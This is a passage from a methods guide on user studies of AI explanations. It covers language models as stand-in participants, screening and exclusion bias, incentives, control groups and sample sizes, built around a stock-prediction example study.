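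Several language models did better than that before seeing any explanations or examples of the program's output. They matched the program more than 70 per cent of the time on several sets of texts. To reach 70 per cent, a simulator that matches all the program's correct answers must also match 40 per cent of its errors, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The language models and the program apparently got many of the same texts wrong. So testing on the program's errors, where a person who simply knew the right answers would score badly, was only a partial safeguard.

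Explanations then made little difference to the scores. Three of the four language models did slightly better with them, and the fourth did slightly worse. In one set of biographies, the score was 71.2 per cent whether the explanation linked dentists to words such as "teeth" or mentioned only words about professors and scholarship. Telling the language model explicitly to simulate the program generally lowered its score.

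One remedy is to hide the categories' names, so that "dentist" becomes "Class 1" and general knowledge is no longer enough. But Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then do well just by revealing the names. They invented a worthless explanation that only gave the profession behind each label, and it outperformed every genuine method because the language model could go back to answering from general knowledge.

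The language models in these experiments were small (at most 15 billion parameters) and did not reason step by step, so the best current models might use explanations better. They would also know more about most tasks, which could lead them to rely more on the shortcut. A leading model that saw charts of share prices might guess that a simple predictor repeats the last price, because textbooks describe such predictors. A correct guess would then not be evidence that the six examples had helped.

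Human experts can also use their own domain knowledge to predict a model's output. An experienced nurse may predict a good blood-pressure model's output by predicting the patient's blood pressure, and a researcher might wrongly attribute the nurse's accuracy to the summary. Students' lack of domain knowledge is an advantage here, because whatever they know about the model's behaviour is more likely to have come from the study.

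Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, are more optimistic about simulated participants. They argue that a language model does not have to match people's scores, only the order in which people rank different explanations. Let μ be people's average score with an explanation and ε the amount by which the language model's average differs from it. For two explanations, i and j, the language model is certain to get the order right if

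|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|.

If the stand-in scored 10 points higher than the students with both stock summaries, INSIGHTS would still rank first, by 87 to 78. If it scored 2 points higher with INSIGHTS and 12 points higher with ProtoDash, ProtoDash would rank first, by 80 to 79. The closer two explanations' scores are, the less error it takes to reverse their ranking. Kenny and colleagues accordingly expect their approach to work best for explanations of very different types. These two are very similar, since both summarize the same predictor in six charts.

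They tested 14 models that can read text and images on adapted versions of five published studies. One was Chen and colleagues' experiment on income predictions, in which people made better decisions with examples than with feature weights. Across all five studies, the average correlation between the models' rankings and people's was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. GPT-5 mini had the highest average, 0.88, ahead of larger models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, so the most capable model won't necessarily give the most human answers.

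That average is less impressive than it looks, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions can be ranked in six ways, and half of those rankings have a correlation of at least 0.5 with any given ranking, so a model that ranked the conditions at random would appear to agree with people half the time. Kenny and colleagues also treated the human rankings as fixed. In one study, people's scores were 63.6, 61.4 and 59.0 per cent, close enough that another sample of people might have produced a different order.

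Only one of the five studies had professionals as participants. Seventy healthcare workers each used one of three kinds of explanation to improve a prediction model by changing its training data. The average correlation was 0.57, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.21 to 0.64, the widest of the five. Two of the language models ranked the explanations in nearly the opposite order from the healthcare workers. This does not prove that experts are harder to simulate than lay people, because the task was also more complicated and the differences between the human groups were small. Still, this study is the closest to a test of language models as stand-in experts, and its results give little reason to rely on them.

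The two papers are compatible. Explanations may shift a language model's answers only slightly and still shift them in the same direction as people's. Kenny and colleagues encountered the shortcut too. They adapted Chen and colleagues' second task, guessing professions from biographies, but left it out of their main results because the models did so well unaided that explanations had little room to help. For another study, on blood alcohol, they replaced a well-known formula with invented data and meaningless labels so that the models could not answer from memory.

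A language model could be most useful before any people take part. If it can answer a question about the stock predictor without seeing the summary, a well-informed person may too, so the researchers should replace the question. They could also test it on an invented predictor with an unusual rule, such as repeating the price from three days earlier, to check that the six examples contain enough information to find the rule. Running it a thousand times would give a precise estimate of how that language model answers, but the answers would not vary as a thousand people's would. Kenny and colleagues recommend using such tests alongside studies with people, not instead of them.

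## How should participants be screened?

Eini Porat and colleagues screened the students in the stock-prediction study for colour-blindness and difficulty reading graphs, either of which could have hidden a real difference between the summaries. Screens have different purposes, and a person who passes one can easily fail another.

| Screen | What it checks | Example for a study with stock charts |
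|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Whether the person can take part at all | Can you tell the red line from the green line? |
| Ability | Whether they have a skill the task depends on | On which day was the price highest? |
| Comprehension | Whether they know what the task is | Should you pick the most accurate forecast, or the one from the model you saw? |
| Attention | Whether they are reading | To show that you are reading this, choose "strongly disagree" |

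### Who is eligible

An eligibility rule makes sense when people can't do the task without meeting it. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, asked 100 people to rate descriptions of what individual units in an image-recognition network respond to. They required normal colour vision because some descriptions named colours and people need colour to tell many bird species apart. In a stock chart, colour only shows which line is which. Drawing the forecast as a dashed line and the price as a solid one would also show this, and colour-blind people could then take part. Some doctors and nurses are colour-blind too, and they will have to read whatever charts their hospital adopts.

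Language proficiency matters more, because a participant who misreads a question may look like one who misunderstood the model. Researchers should check it before the study starts. Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, asked about English proficiency among their last questions. By then, participants who had struggled with the task might have rated their English lower because of it.

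Many online studies also select people by their work record. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) recruited people in the United States who had completed at least 50 tasks on Mechanical Turk and had 99 per cent of their work approved. La Rosa and Gilpin required more than 100 earlier submissions and an approval rate above 90 per cent, and recruited from a pool that the website Prolific had vetted for AI evaluation work. Such rules keep out careless workers but favour people who are unusually practised at taking studies.

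### Who can read the charts

Eini Porat and colleagues used one basic question to check that students could read the charts. The paper's main text doesn't say what happened to those who got it wrong, or how many the researchers turned away.

A single question is a weak test of graph reading. Suppose that 80 per cent of applicants read graphs well and answer it correctly 95 per cent of the time, while the rest guess among three options. A third of the poor readers would pass, making up about 8 per cent of those admitted. With five such questions and a pass mark of four, only 4.5 per cent of the poor readers would pass, making up about 1 per cent of those admitted. The longer test would also turn away fewer good readers, 2 per cent instead of 5, because applicants could miss one question and still pass.

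Psychologists have developed tests of how well people read charts. The Graph Literacy Scale has 13 questions, and there is also a four-question short form. On tests like these, people read a value off a chart, compare values or find a trend, and draw a conclusion that goes beyond the points shown. For a stock chart, the easiest kind of question would be what the price was on a certain day, and a harder one would be when it rose fastest. Some questions use a misleading axis to test whether people notice.

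A general test may still not measure how well participants can compare two lines that nearly overlap, which is the skill that matters most here. Researchers could add a question about whether the forecast was above or below the price on a given day. They should use a chart from a different predictor, because asking whether the forecast lags behind the price would give away what participants are meant to discover.

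A stricter screening test narrows the group that the result describes. Suppose INSIGHTS adds 10 points to the scores of people who read charts well and nothing to anyone else's. A study that admits only good chart readers will report a gain of 10 points, but the average gain would be 6 points in a hospital where three fifths of the staff read charts well. Researchers could avoid this problem by admitting everyone, recording their chart-reading scores, and checking whether the summary helps good and poor chart readers equally. This would take more participants, but the results would be more useful to a hospital.

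Testing people first can affect the results, because measuring something before a treatment can change how people react to the treatment (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025, *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*). Five questions about charts might lead participants to study the summary more closely. Blackwell and colleagues note that some priming effects last for weeks, so holding the test on an earlier day may not solve this. The comparison between two summaries is still fair if everyone takes the same test, but the result applies to people who have just been thinking about charts.

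### Who has understood the instructions

In the experiment where people predicted an agent's actions, Lage and colleagues made participants pass a quiz on the instructions before showing them the summary. A quiz can only find the misunderstandings its questions cover, and some participants in the grid task who passed still ignored the rule that the agent moved by colour alone.

Liu and colleagues asked people to predict things such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with different kinds of help from an AI. Before the training phase, participants answered questions about the study, and a notice warned that any wrong answer would disqualify them. One version had a four-option question and two true-or-false questions, so someone guessing had a 1 in 16 chance of passing. The paper's captions say only that people had to select the correct answers before they could proceed, which could mean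 that they were allowed to try again. With unlimited attempts, anyone can eventually pass, so the quiz may teach people about the study but doesn't screen them.

Participants also lose out under a harsh rule when the researchers word a question badly. Many participants found one of Liu and colleagues' questions tricky, so the researchers rewrote it and put the instructions on the same page as the quiz. They called the quiz questions attention checks, which was partly accurate because a careful reader could look up the answers.

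During training, Liu and colleagues also quizzed people on the explanations. After each example, participants had to identify one feature that counted towards the prediction and one that counted against it, and they had to wait at least five seconds before submitting an answer. The group with no AI help did not get this quiz, so any advantage for the other groups could have come partly from being made to stop and think. A study of example summaries can avoid this problem by giving every group the same questions.

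### Who is paying attention

Buçinca and colleagues used two common-sense questions, such as "What color is the sky?", in their experiments on the fat content of food. These questions screened out 17 of 200 people in the first experiment and 11 of 113 in the second. Hardly anyone who reads such a question will get it wrong, so it rarely excludes an honest participant. But a correct answer only shows that a person read that question, and someone could answer correctly and then click through six charts without looking at them.

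Some researchers screen by speed instead. La Rosa and Gilpin's participants took a median of about 30 minutes, and the researchers dropped three who finished in under ten. Minimum times are riskier when groups see different explanations. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people with interactive explanations took about 12 minutes and the others about seven, so a five-minute cut-off would probably have removed more of the faster group. The same could happen with example summaries. The INSIGHTS group in the stock-prediction study found the task less demanding, and if they also worked faster, a minimum time would have removed more of them.

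### Why late exclusions can bias a comparison

If researchers exclude participants for something that happened after they saw the explanation, the randomly assigned groups may no longer be similar, because the explanation can affect who is excluded.

Suppose 200 people are split equally between a short summary and a long one, and each group has 50 careful people and 50 hasty ones. The summaries are equally good, so careful people score 80 per cent with either, and hasty people score 50 per cent. An attention check comes at the end, when most of the hasty people with the long summary are bored and answer the check at random.

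| | Short summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|
| Careful people who pass the check | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Hasty people who pass the check | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Average score of everyone | 65% | 65% |
| Average score of those who pass | 67% | 75% |

After the exclusions, the long summary seems to be eight points better, even though it taught people nothing extra. Its score is higher because it bored the weakest participants, who were then excluded.

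Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, give a general formula for this kind of error. For the example above, it reduces to

difference among those kept = true difference + γ(u₁ − u₀),

where u₁ and u₀ are the shares of careful people left in the two groups, and γ is how much being careful adds to a person's score. Careful people make up 50 of the 60 kept in the long-summary group and 50 of the 90 kept in the other. The error is therefore 30 × (0.833 − 0.556), or 8.3 points. Recruiting more people would not shrink it. Nor does it always favour the same side. If the long summary had instead driven away 30 of the careful people, perhaps because they were the ones who read all of it, and everyone else had passed, its average would have fallen to 59 per cent.

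Researchers often take this risk. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experiments published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. In 35 of them, the researchers selected or adjusted their data using something the treatment could have affected, and in about a quarter of the 75, they dropped participants on that basis.

The study by Suffian and colleagues shows how this can arise in research on explanations. Participants played a game in which they chose plants to feed an alien creature. A control group got no explanations, and two other groups got counterfactual suggestions, one from the program UFCE and the other from DiCE. Of the 101 people who started, 86 finished. In a survey after the game, the researchers told people to choose "I prefer not to answer" for one item, and excluded anyone who chose something else.

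| | Control | UFCE | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the study | 27 | 23 | 36 |
| Failed the attention item | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Lost to technical faults | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Kept | 24 | 20 | 26 |

The attention item excluded 22 per cent of the DiCE group and 10 per cent of the other two groups combined. With so few people, the difference could well be chance. But it could also mean that DiCE's suggestions frustrated people, in which case those who remained were probably more patient. That would have improved the DiCE group's results, yet it still did worse than the UFCE group in the game, so the exclusions are unlikely to explain UFCE's lead. They are a bigger concern for DiCE's narrower advantage over the control group (p = 0.037). People who received explanations also answered 20 survey questions, while the control group answered eight.

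Suffian and colleagues found no significant difference in age or gender between the groups they kept, but groups that match on both can still differ in patience. The 15 people who never finished raise the same concern. The paper's table of participants starts with the 86 who finished, so it doesn't show whether one version of the game led more people to quit.

A study's design can limit the bias that comes from excluding participants. In Buçinca and colleagues' first experiment, every participant saw both kinds of explanation. Excluding someone removed their answers for both, so neither format could end up with the more careful people. Their second experiment also compared separate groups, some with explanations and some without, and one of its two common-sense questions came after the task. Exclusions could have unbalanced those groups, although only 11 people were excluded.

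The safest remedy is to screen people before they see the summary. *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) discusses the common practice of dropping people who fail a question about whether they took in what the experiment showed them. If everyone answers the check before the treatment, researchers can drop those who fail and get an unbiased estimate of the effect among people who pass. If the check comes after the treatment, they can usually only estimate upper and lower limits for the effect among people who would have passed whichever group they were in.

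Those limits can be too wide to be useful. Suppose the test in the example above had only one question. Of the people who passed the attention check, 60 out of 90 answered it correctly with the short summary and 45 out of 60 with the long one. Suppose also that anyone who passed the check after the long summary would have passed after the short one. The fair comparison is between those 60 people and the 60 in the short-summary group who would also have passed after the long summary, but nobody knows which of the 90 they are. They could include all 30 people who answered wrongly, which would make their score 50 per cent, or none of them, which would make it 100 per cent. The long-summary group scored 75 per cent, so the short summary could be anything from 25 percentage points worse to 25 points better.

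An early check can't identify participants who stop paying attention later. Researchers can still include a late check, as long as they keep everyone in the main analysis and treat the pass rate as a result. Participants who skim belong in the analysis because hospital managers will skim too. If twice as many people lose interest with one summary as with the other, that difference matters to anyone choosing between them.

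### Answers written by AI

None of these screens would reliably stop a participant who gives the questions to a chatbot. A chatbot can answer a question about the colour of the sky, follow an instruction to choose a certain option, and find the answers to a quiz in the instructions. Many language models can also read charts. Kenny and colleagues used models as simulated participants, which is much the same task that a dishonest participant would give a chatbot. Stricter checks could even make the sample worse by excluding tired people while letting chatbots through.

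In the stock-prediction study, participants could most easily have used a chatbot for the open question about how the model works, by pasting in its fluent paragraph about trends and volatility. For the identification questions, they would also have had to send it pictures of the charts. Suppose that a tenth of each group had used a chatbot for the identification questions, and that it got 95 per cent right with either summary. If the other participants scored 68 and 77 per cent, the group averages would be 70.7 and 78.8. Both summaries would look better than they were, and the gap between them would shrink from 9 points to about 8.

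Excluding everyone who seems to have used AI creates the same problem as other late exclusions. People who find a summary confusing have more reason to ask a chatbot for help, so the exclusions may remove more struggling readers from the group given the worse summary. Software meant to recognise AI-written text can also wrongly flag people who write formally.

It is better to prevent participants from using AI. Researchers can run sessions in person or over a video call, at least for some participants, and compare those scores with the unsupervised ones. Suffian and colleagues had an online facilitator who answered technical questions and could watch the sessions live. In unsupervised sessions, researchers can ask plainly for participants' own impressions, then ask afterwards whether they used AI, promising that the answer won't affect payment. They can then report how many people in each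 group said they had.

### What to fix in advance and what to report

Before collecting data, researchers should write down the wording of every check, the pass mark, whether participants can retry, and whether the check comes before or after the summary. Otherwise, even three optional exclusions, such as a time limit, an attention item and a graph question, allow eight versions of the data. Dropping a few people could move a p-value like the stock-prediction study's 0.08 below 0.05, so readers need to know that the researchers chose the exclusion rules before seeing the scores.

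The main result should include everyone who passed the early screens and was assigned to a summary, with a stated rule for counting people who quit before finishing. Researchers can add a second analysis that excludes people who failed later checks, as long as they label it as such. If the two results differ, the exclusions may have caused the difference.

The paper should also give the number of people at each stage, from those who applied to those in the final analysis, and split the numbers by group after assignment. Suffian and colleagues set their criteria in advance and reported how many people each criterion removed from each group, so readers can see that the losses were uneven. For the stock-prediction study, the most useful missing number is how many students the graph-reading screen excluded. If it excluded two, the results describe science students in general, but if it excluded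 50, they describe science students who are good with charts, and a hospital would have more reason to test its own staff before relying on a summary.

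## How do pay and bonuses affect the results?

Participants receive a fixed payment however badly they answer, while a bonus for correct answers gives them a reason to try harder. The stock-prediction study paid students well for their time but gave them almost no financial reason to answer correctly. Whether that affected the results depends on the kind of test, because financial incentives improve performance on some tasks but make no difference to it, or even worsen it, on others.

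### What the raffle was worth

Eini Porat and colleagues paid participants $8 for 15 minutes, or $32 an hour. If their $20 raffle had one prize, it was worth about 19 cents to the average participant, about 2 per cent of the fixed payment. The paper's main text does not give the number of prizes or the score needed to be one of the "best performers".

Suppose that everyone with four correct answers entered the draw. Students got about 72 per cent of answers right. If each answer independently had that chance of being right, 27 per cent of students (0.72⁴) would have qualified. That is 28 people, each with a 1 in 28 chance of winning $20, so each entry had an expected value of 71 cents. A student might raise her chance on the last question from 72 to 82 per cent by studying the lines for another minute, but this could help her qualify only if she got the other three right, a 37 per cent chance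 (0.72³). The expected value of the extra minute is therefore 0.10 × 0.37 × 71 cents, or just under 3 cents. If she felt sure she had already missed a question, it would be worth nothing to her.

The value also depends on how many people qualify. A place in the draw would be worth $4 if five people did and 40 cents if fifty did. The students could not know how many would qualify, so they could not tell what a correct answer was worth.

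A prize for top scorers also rewards risk-taking. Suppose a student can't decide between two theories of the predictor, one of which is right, and the theories give different answers to all four questions. She can follow one theory throughout, which gives her an even chance of four correct answers or none, or follow each theory on two questions, which guarantees two correct answers. A fixed bonus per correct answer would pay the same on average either way, but a prize for top scorers would favor following one theory if two correct answers were too few to win.

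| Bonus | One theory throughout | Each theory twice |
|---|---|---|
| Raffle among people with four correct answers | Even chance of entering | No chance of entering |
| $1 for each correct answer | Even chance of $4 or nothing | $2 for certain |
| $4 if one random question is correct | Even chance of $4 or nothing | Even chance of $4 or nothing |

The raffle favours the gamble, while payment per answer favours hedging if the student dislikes risk. Paying for one random question favours neither, so a student who leans even slightly towards one theory does best to follow it. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) quotes a study that paid this way, with a $1 bonus if one randomly chosen prediction was correct. The drawback is that luck matters more, since someone with three correct answers out of four would still have a one in four chance of getting no bonus.

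Gambling and hedging both produce two correct answers on average, so the raffle doesn't necessarily change a group's mean score. But if students gamble, their scores vary more, which makes a difference between two summaries harder to detect.

### Payment per answer, flat pay and no pay

Lage and colleagues paid participants $1.50 plus a bonus of up to $1 for performance. If they divided the bonus evenly over the nine test predictions, each correct prediction earned 11 cents, and raising the chance of getting one right by ten percentage points was worth about 1 cent. That is even less than the raffle offered. But the bonus could add two thirds to a participant's fixed pay, and participants didn't have to beat anyone else to earn it.

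In the stock-prediction study, the small prize was a bigger problem than the raffle. If Eini Porat and colleagues had instead divided their $20 among all the correct answers, each answer would have earned about 7 cents, so changing the format alone would not have helped.

Buçinca and colleagues paid participants a flat $2 for about 7 minutes of predicting an AI's decisions (about $17 an hour) and a flat $5 for about 10 minutes of making the decisions with its help (about $30 an hour). Participants lost no money by accepting the AI's mistakes, so a bonus for correct decisions might have led some of them to check its explanations more carefully. Pay is also another difference between the two experiments. According to Buçinca and colleagues, the higher-paid participants put less thought into the explanations, so generous flat pay alone does not seem to ensure close attention.

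Unpaid participants can also produce usable results. For *ProDG*, Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026) ran an anonymous online questionnaire about prototypes for image classifiers, with no payment and no time limit. On one set of photographs, participants picked the explanation that matched the image 73 per cent of the time, significantly more often than chance. But people who do such a task for free probably find it interesting, and may study the examples more closely than a typical user would.

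### When money changes performance

Economists usually pay participants according to how well they do, while psychologists usually pay a flat fee or give course credit. Hertwig and Ortmann (2001), in *Experimental practices in economics*, suggested that psychologists should pay for performance too, so that people would think harder about their decisions. A reply, *Financial incentives do not pave the road to good experimentation* (2001), objected that money can distort how people see a task and make them worse at it.

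*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that varied the reward for good performance. Most often, the reward did not change average performance. It helped mainly where extra effort improves results, as in memory tests and clerical work. Adding a small reward where there had been none changed behaviour more often than raising a small reward to a large one. Camerer and Hogarth did not search for studies systematically, and they invite readers to treat their conclusions as conjectures.

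In one experiment in their review, pay improved unaided recall more than recognition, which matters for how researchers test understanding. Libby and Lipe showed people 28 checks that a company might use to prevent accounting errors. Some participants got a flat $2. Others earned 10 cents for each check they remembered, with an extra $5 for each of the top five scorers. The reward made people work about three minutes longer. When they had to recall the checks unaided, they remembered 12.0 instead of 9.8. When they only had to recognise them in a longer list, they got 16.3 instead of 15.8.

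The students in the stock-prediction study also had to recognise something, so a larger bonus might have raised their scores only slightly. The comparison is loose, because they were judging new charts rather than remembering old ones. Forecasting the predictor's output or describing how it works is more like recall, since participants have to produce the answer themselves, so researchers who use those tests have more reason to offer a bonus.

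Effort also makes little difference when a task is very easy or very hard. In an experiment by Kahneman, Peavler and Onuska, people heard four digits and repeated them, sometimes adding one to each. A larger reward made their pupils widen more, a sign of greater effort, but their answers were no more accurate, because they already got 88 per cent right with a small reward. Two of the four stock questions had a success rate of about 80 per cent, which left only moderate room for improvement.

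Trying harder can even lower scores. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to use students' grades to predict which of them had won honours, and gave them a simple formula that was right 70 per cent of the time. People with no reward mostly used the formula and got 66 per cent right. People who earned 10 cents per trial tended to abandon it for their own judgment and got 63 per cent right. Similarly, a student who badly wants a bonus could wrongly reject the idea that the stock predictor repeats the last price because it seems too simple.

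Rewards often reduce the variation between people even when they don't change the average. That would help a study comparing two summaries, because a difference between groups is easier to detect when scores within each group are similar.

### Incentives in studies of people and AI

Kaur and colleagues reviewed 97 papers in which online workers made decisions with an AI's help. Bonuses appeared in 52 of them, but only 12 discussed how incentives might have affected the results. Researchers rarely explained how they chose the amounts. The few papers that varied the reward reached different conclusions. One found that rewards affected how much people over-relied on the AI, while another found that the amount at stake did not change lay people's trust in a model.

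*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a more detailed test in which some raters earned a bonus for accuracy. Without AI help, raters got 67.3 per cent right with no bonus and 68.9 per cent with one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.30). On the items the AI model had got wrong, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 67.1 per cent (p = 0.049). Those items were harder, so extra effort may have mattered more. The bonus cannot have helped these raters resist the model's mistakes, because they saw no AI advice. With two kinds of AI assistance, accuracy was slightly lower with the bonus, but not significantly. One p-value just under 0.05 among several comparisons is weak evidence that bonuses help with hard items.

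A bonus can also reward a way of working instead of a correct answer. In one condition of *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people could earn an extra 6 pence for solving a problem independently when the AI was probably wrong, but not when it was probably right. This bonus might suit a company that wants its staff to question an AI. It would be a poor way to test whether examples reveal an AI's mistakes, because the payments themselves would encourage people to distrust the AI when it was probably wrong.

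### Effort that real users would not make

If a bonus makes students study six charts more closely, their scores may overstate what a summary would teach people at work, who may read it less carefully. Buçinca and colleagues cite research showing that people avoid effortful thinking even in medical diagnosis.

One argument for bonuses is that doctors have a stake in their decisions, so a bonus could bring a student's motivation closer to a doctor's. In Kaur and colleagues' review, 36 of the 97 papers gave a specific purpose for their incentives, mostly to make the experiment more realistic. *Raising the Stakes* (2025), for instance, combined a performance bonus with wording about risk to simulate the consequences of a diagnosis.

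A few dollars are still a crude substitute for a doctor's concern for her patients. That concern may make her careful, but it also takes her away from the charts whenever somebody needs treatment, whereas a bonus doesn't interrupt a student's work.

A bonus makes sense if researchers want to know what a careful reader can learn from a summary. If they want to know what ordinary users will learn, they should leave out the bonus and let people stop reading when they like. Hertwig and Ortmann recommended running experiments with and without bonuses where the evidence is unclear, which here would mean offering a bonus to a random half of each summary group.

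That could also show why one summary works better. The ProtoDash group had found the task more demanding. If a bonus led them to work harder and they caught up, the advantage of INSIGHTS would be that it saves effort. If the gap remained, INSIGHTS would probably be giving people information they could not get from the ProtoDash charts however hard they tried.

### A better bonus for the same money

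The stock-prediction study could have given students a stronger incentive without spending more. If Eini Porat and colleagues had paid $5 for the session (a rate of $20 an hour) plus $1 for each correct answer, the average student would have earned $7.89 at the observed scores, and the whole group about $813. The study actually paid $844, assuming one prize. Raising the chance of answering a question correctly by ten percentage points would have been worth 10 cents to every student, instead of about 3 cents to a student who hoped to qualify for the raffle.

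Participants need to understand such a scheme before they start, so simple rules are better. Only five of the papers in Kaur and colleagues' review discussed how researchers had explained the payments, and one of those included a question about the bonus in its comprehension test. *Experimental methods revisiting*, a critique from within experimental economics, argues that economists should reconsider their heavy reliance on monetary incentives, especially where it makes experiments less clear or engaging.

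Researchers should tell people what they have earned only after the last question, so that the bonus does not act as feedback during the test. A bonus for accuracy also gives people more reason to ask a chatbot for answers.

### Paying students fairly

The fixed payment should be fair without the bonus, since some people will be given a worse summary. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) paid online workers $2.50 for an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, plus a 5-cent bonus for each correct answer out of 20. Anyone who took longer than 21 minutes earned less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour before the bonus. For a related in-person study, Lai and colleagues paid graduate students $10 per half-hour.

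Performance pay can also treat the groups in an experiment unequally. If only students with four correct answers entered the stock-prediction raffle, about 35 per cent of the INSIGHTS group would have qualified, against 21 per cent of the ProtoDash group, judging by each group's average score. A separate draw for each group, with equal odds, would remove the INSIGHTS group's advantage without affecting the comparison.

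Researchers should also pay bonuses the way they say they will. In one study that Kaur and colleagues describe, participants were told that at least the top half would receive a $2 bonus for thorough work, but everyone received it. Nobody lost money, but the researchers had misled participants about how they would award it. Participants who learn of this may doubt the next study's promises, and a bonus they don't believe in cannot motivate them.

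Paying people $8 to look at charts is unlikely to tempt them to accept risks they would otherwise refuse, as high pay can. Pressure from a teacher is a more realistic problem. Students may feel unable to refuse a request from someone who marks their work, even if the consent form allows it. Lai and colleagues recruited graduate students through mailing lists in their own department, where some recipients might know the researchers. A general announcement, like the one for the stock-prediction study, puts less pressure on any particular student. If a teacher wants to study their own class, a colleague can recruit the students and keep the participants' names from the teacher until the marks are final.

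Camerer and Hogarth describe some students who take part for course credit as "essentially forced to participate", and warn against assuming that they behave like volunteers, who tend to be more motivated. To keep participation voluntary, researchers should offer students who decline another way to earn the same credit, one that takes about as long and is no more unpleasant. The credit should be for taking part, not for correct answers. Otherwise a student given the less helpful charts could get a lower mark in the course.

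## What comparison groups and sample sizes are needed?

Students who saw the INSIGHTS summary got 77 per cent of the stock-prediction questions right. To judge how much the summary helped, a reader would need to know how similar students score with no summary, with six random charts, or with charts from another method.

| Compared with | What a higher score means | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
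| Guessing | People knew something about the answers | Whether they learned it from the summary |
| No summary | The summary taught them something | Whether any other examples would have worked as well |
| Random examples | Careful selection helped | Whether people learned anything, or the random examples misled them |
| A rival method's examples | One method worked better than the other | Whether either method taught people anything |

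Eini Porat and colleagues compared two methods with each other and their students' performance with guessing. They did not include a group without a summary, so we can't tell how much the six charts added. In the insulin experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, people who saw examples did better than chance at naming the deciding factor, but so did people who saw only the advice.

Students scored 68 per cent at picking out a forecasting program's line with the ProtoDash summary and 77 per cent with the INSIGHTS summary. These scores don't show how much either summary helped, because no group tried the task without one. Suppose another 50 students had done so. If the wrong lines strayed far from the price, these students might have scored 60 per cent by choosing the closest line, and the summaries would have added 8 and 17 percentage points. If they had preferred the smoothest line because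 it looked more professional, they might have scored only 20 per cent, and the summaries would have added 48 and 57 points.

### What the control group should see

A control group that skips the summary also gets less practice with the charts. Researchers could instead show this group the same six price charts without the forecasts and ask how a model might predict such prices. Any advantage for the other groups would then come from seeing what the model did.

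The empty explanations in the Social Security experiment by Shymanski and colleagues were a similar control. People who got them did slightly worse than people who got no explanation, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.47). The benefit of useful explanations therefore looked larger when compared with empty explanations than with no explanation. Researchers should include both controls if they can, because an empty explanation may distract people.

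In the car-racing experiment in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, one group saw prototypes, and a control group read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Both groups rated how safely the car would drive in 20 scenarios. In the ten with unfamiliar roads and obstacles, the car failed, and people who had seen prototypes were better at anticipating this. They were not just more cautious in general, because the two groups gave similar ratings for the ten ordinary scenarios.

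That is encouraging evidence for examples, but the paper's account of the experiment gives no significance test.

### Recalculating the stock-prediction result

The 54 students in the ProtoDash group gave 216 answers, and the 49 in the INSIGHTS group gave 196. If every answer is independent of the others, the standard error of a group's score is

√(p(1 − p)/N),

where p is the share of correct answers and N is the number of answers. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For ProtoDash, that gives 0.68 ± 0.062, or 62 to 74 per cent. For INSIGHTS, it gives 0.77 ± 0.059, or 71 to 83 per cent. Both match the published intervals.

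Under the same assumption, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. The nine-point difference is 2.06 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. Because the published scores are rounded, the p-value could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.07. Eini Porat and colleagues report 0.08, and their main text does not name the test they used.

One possible explanation is that their test allowed for correlation between each student's answers. Some students read charts better than others, so a student who gets one question right is more likely to get the next one right too. Four answers from one person then carry less information than four answers from different people. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction for groups of related observations, called the design effect:

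DE = 1 + ρ(m − 1).

Here m is the number of answers per student and ρ is the correlation between them. Dividing the total number of answers by DE gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. If ρ were 1, each student would get all four questions right or all four wrong, and the study would have the equivalent of only 103 independent answers.

| Correlation between a student's answers | Equivalent independent answers | p-value for the nine-point difference |
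|---|---|---|
| 0 | 412 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 317 | 0.07 |
| 0.13 | 296 | 0.08 |
| 0.20 | 258 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 103 | 0.30 |

A weak correlation of about 0.13 between a student's answers would account for the published p-value. Students who got one question right would then have a 76 per cent chance of getting another right, compared with 63 per cent for students who got the first one wrong. The 95 per cent interval for the advantage of INSIGHTS would run from about −1 to 19 points.

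This explanation is conjecture, because Eini Porat and colleagues may have used a different kind of test, such as one that compares the ranks of students' scores. The published intervals are too narrow if the correlation was real. If there was no correlation, they are right, and the evidence for INSIGHTS is a little stronger than the paper reports. The students' individual answers would settle the matter. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends that researchers name the exact test they used and explain how they checked its assumptions, which would have prevented this confusion.

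### How many people to test

Power is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant difference if a difference of a given size really exists. Researchers often aim for 80 per cent. To compare two scores, p₁ and p₂, with that much power and the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent answers. For scores of 68 and 77 per cent, that is 383 answers, or 96 people answering four questions each. If each person's answers are correlated, N must be multiplied by the design effect. The table shows how many people each group needs when the weaker summary's score is 68 per cent.

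| True difference | Four independent questions | Four questions, correlation 0.125 | Twelve questions, correlation 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 326 | 448 | 258 |
| 9 points | 96 | 132 | 76 |
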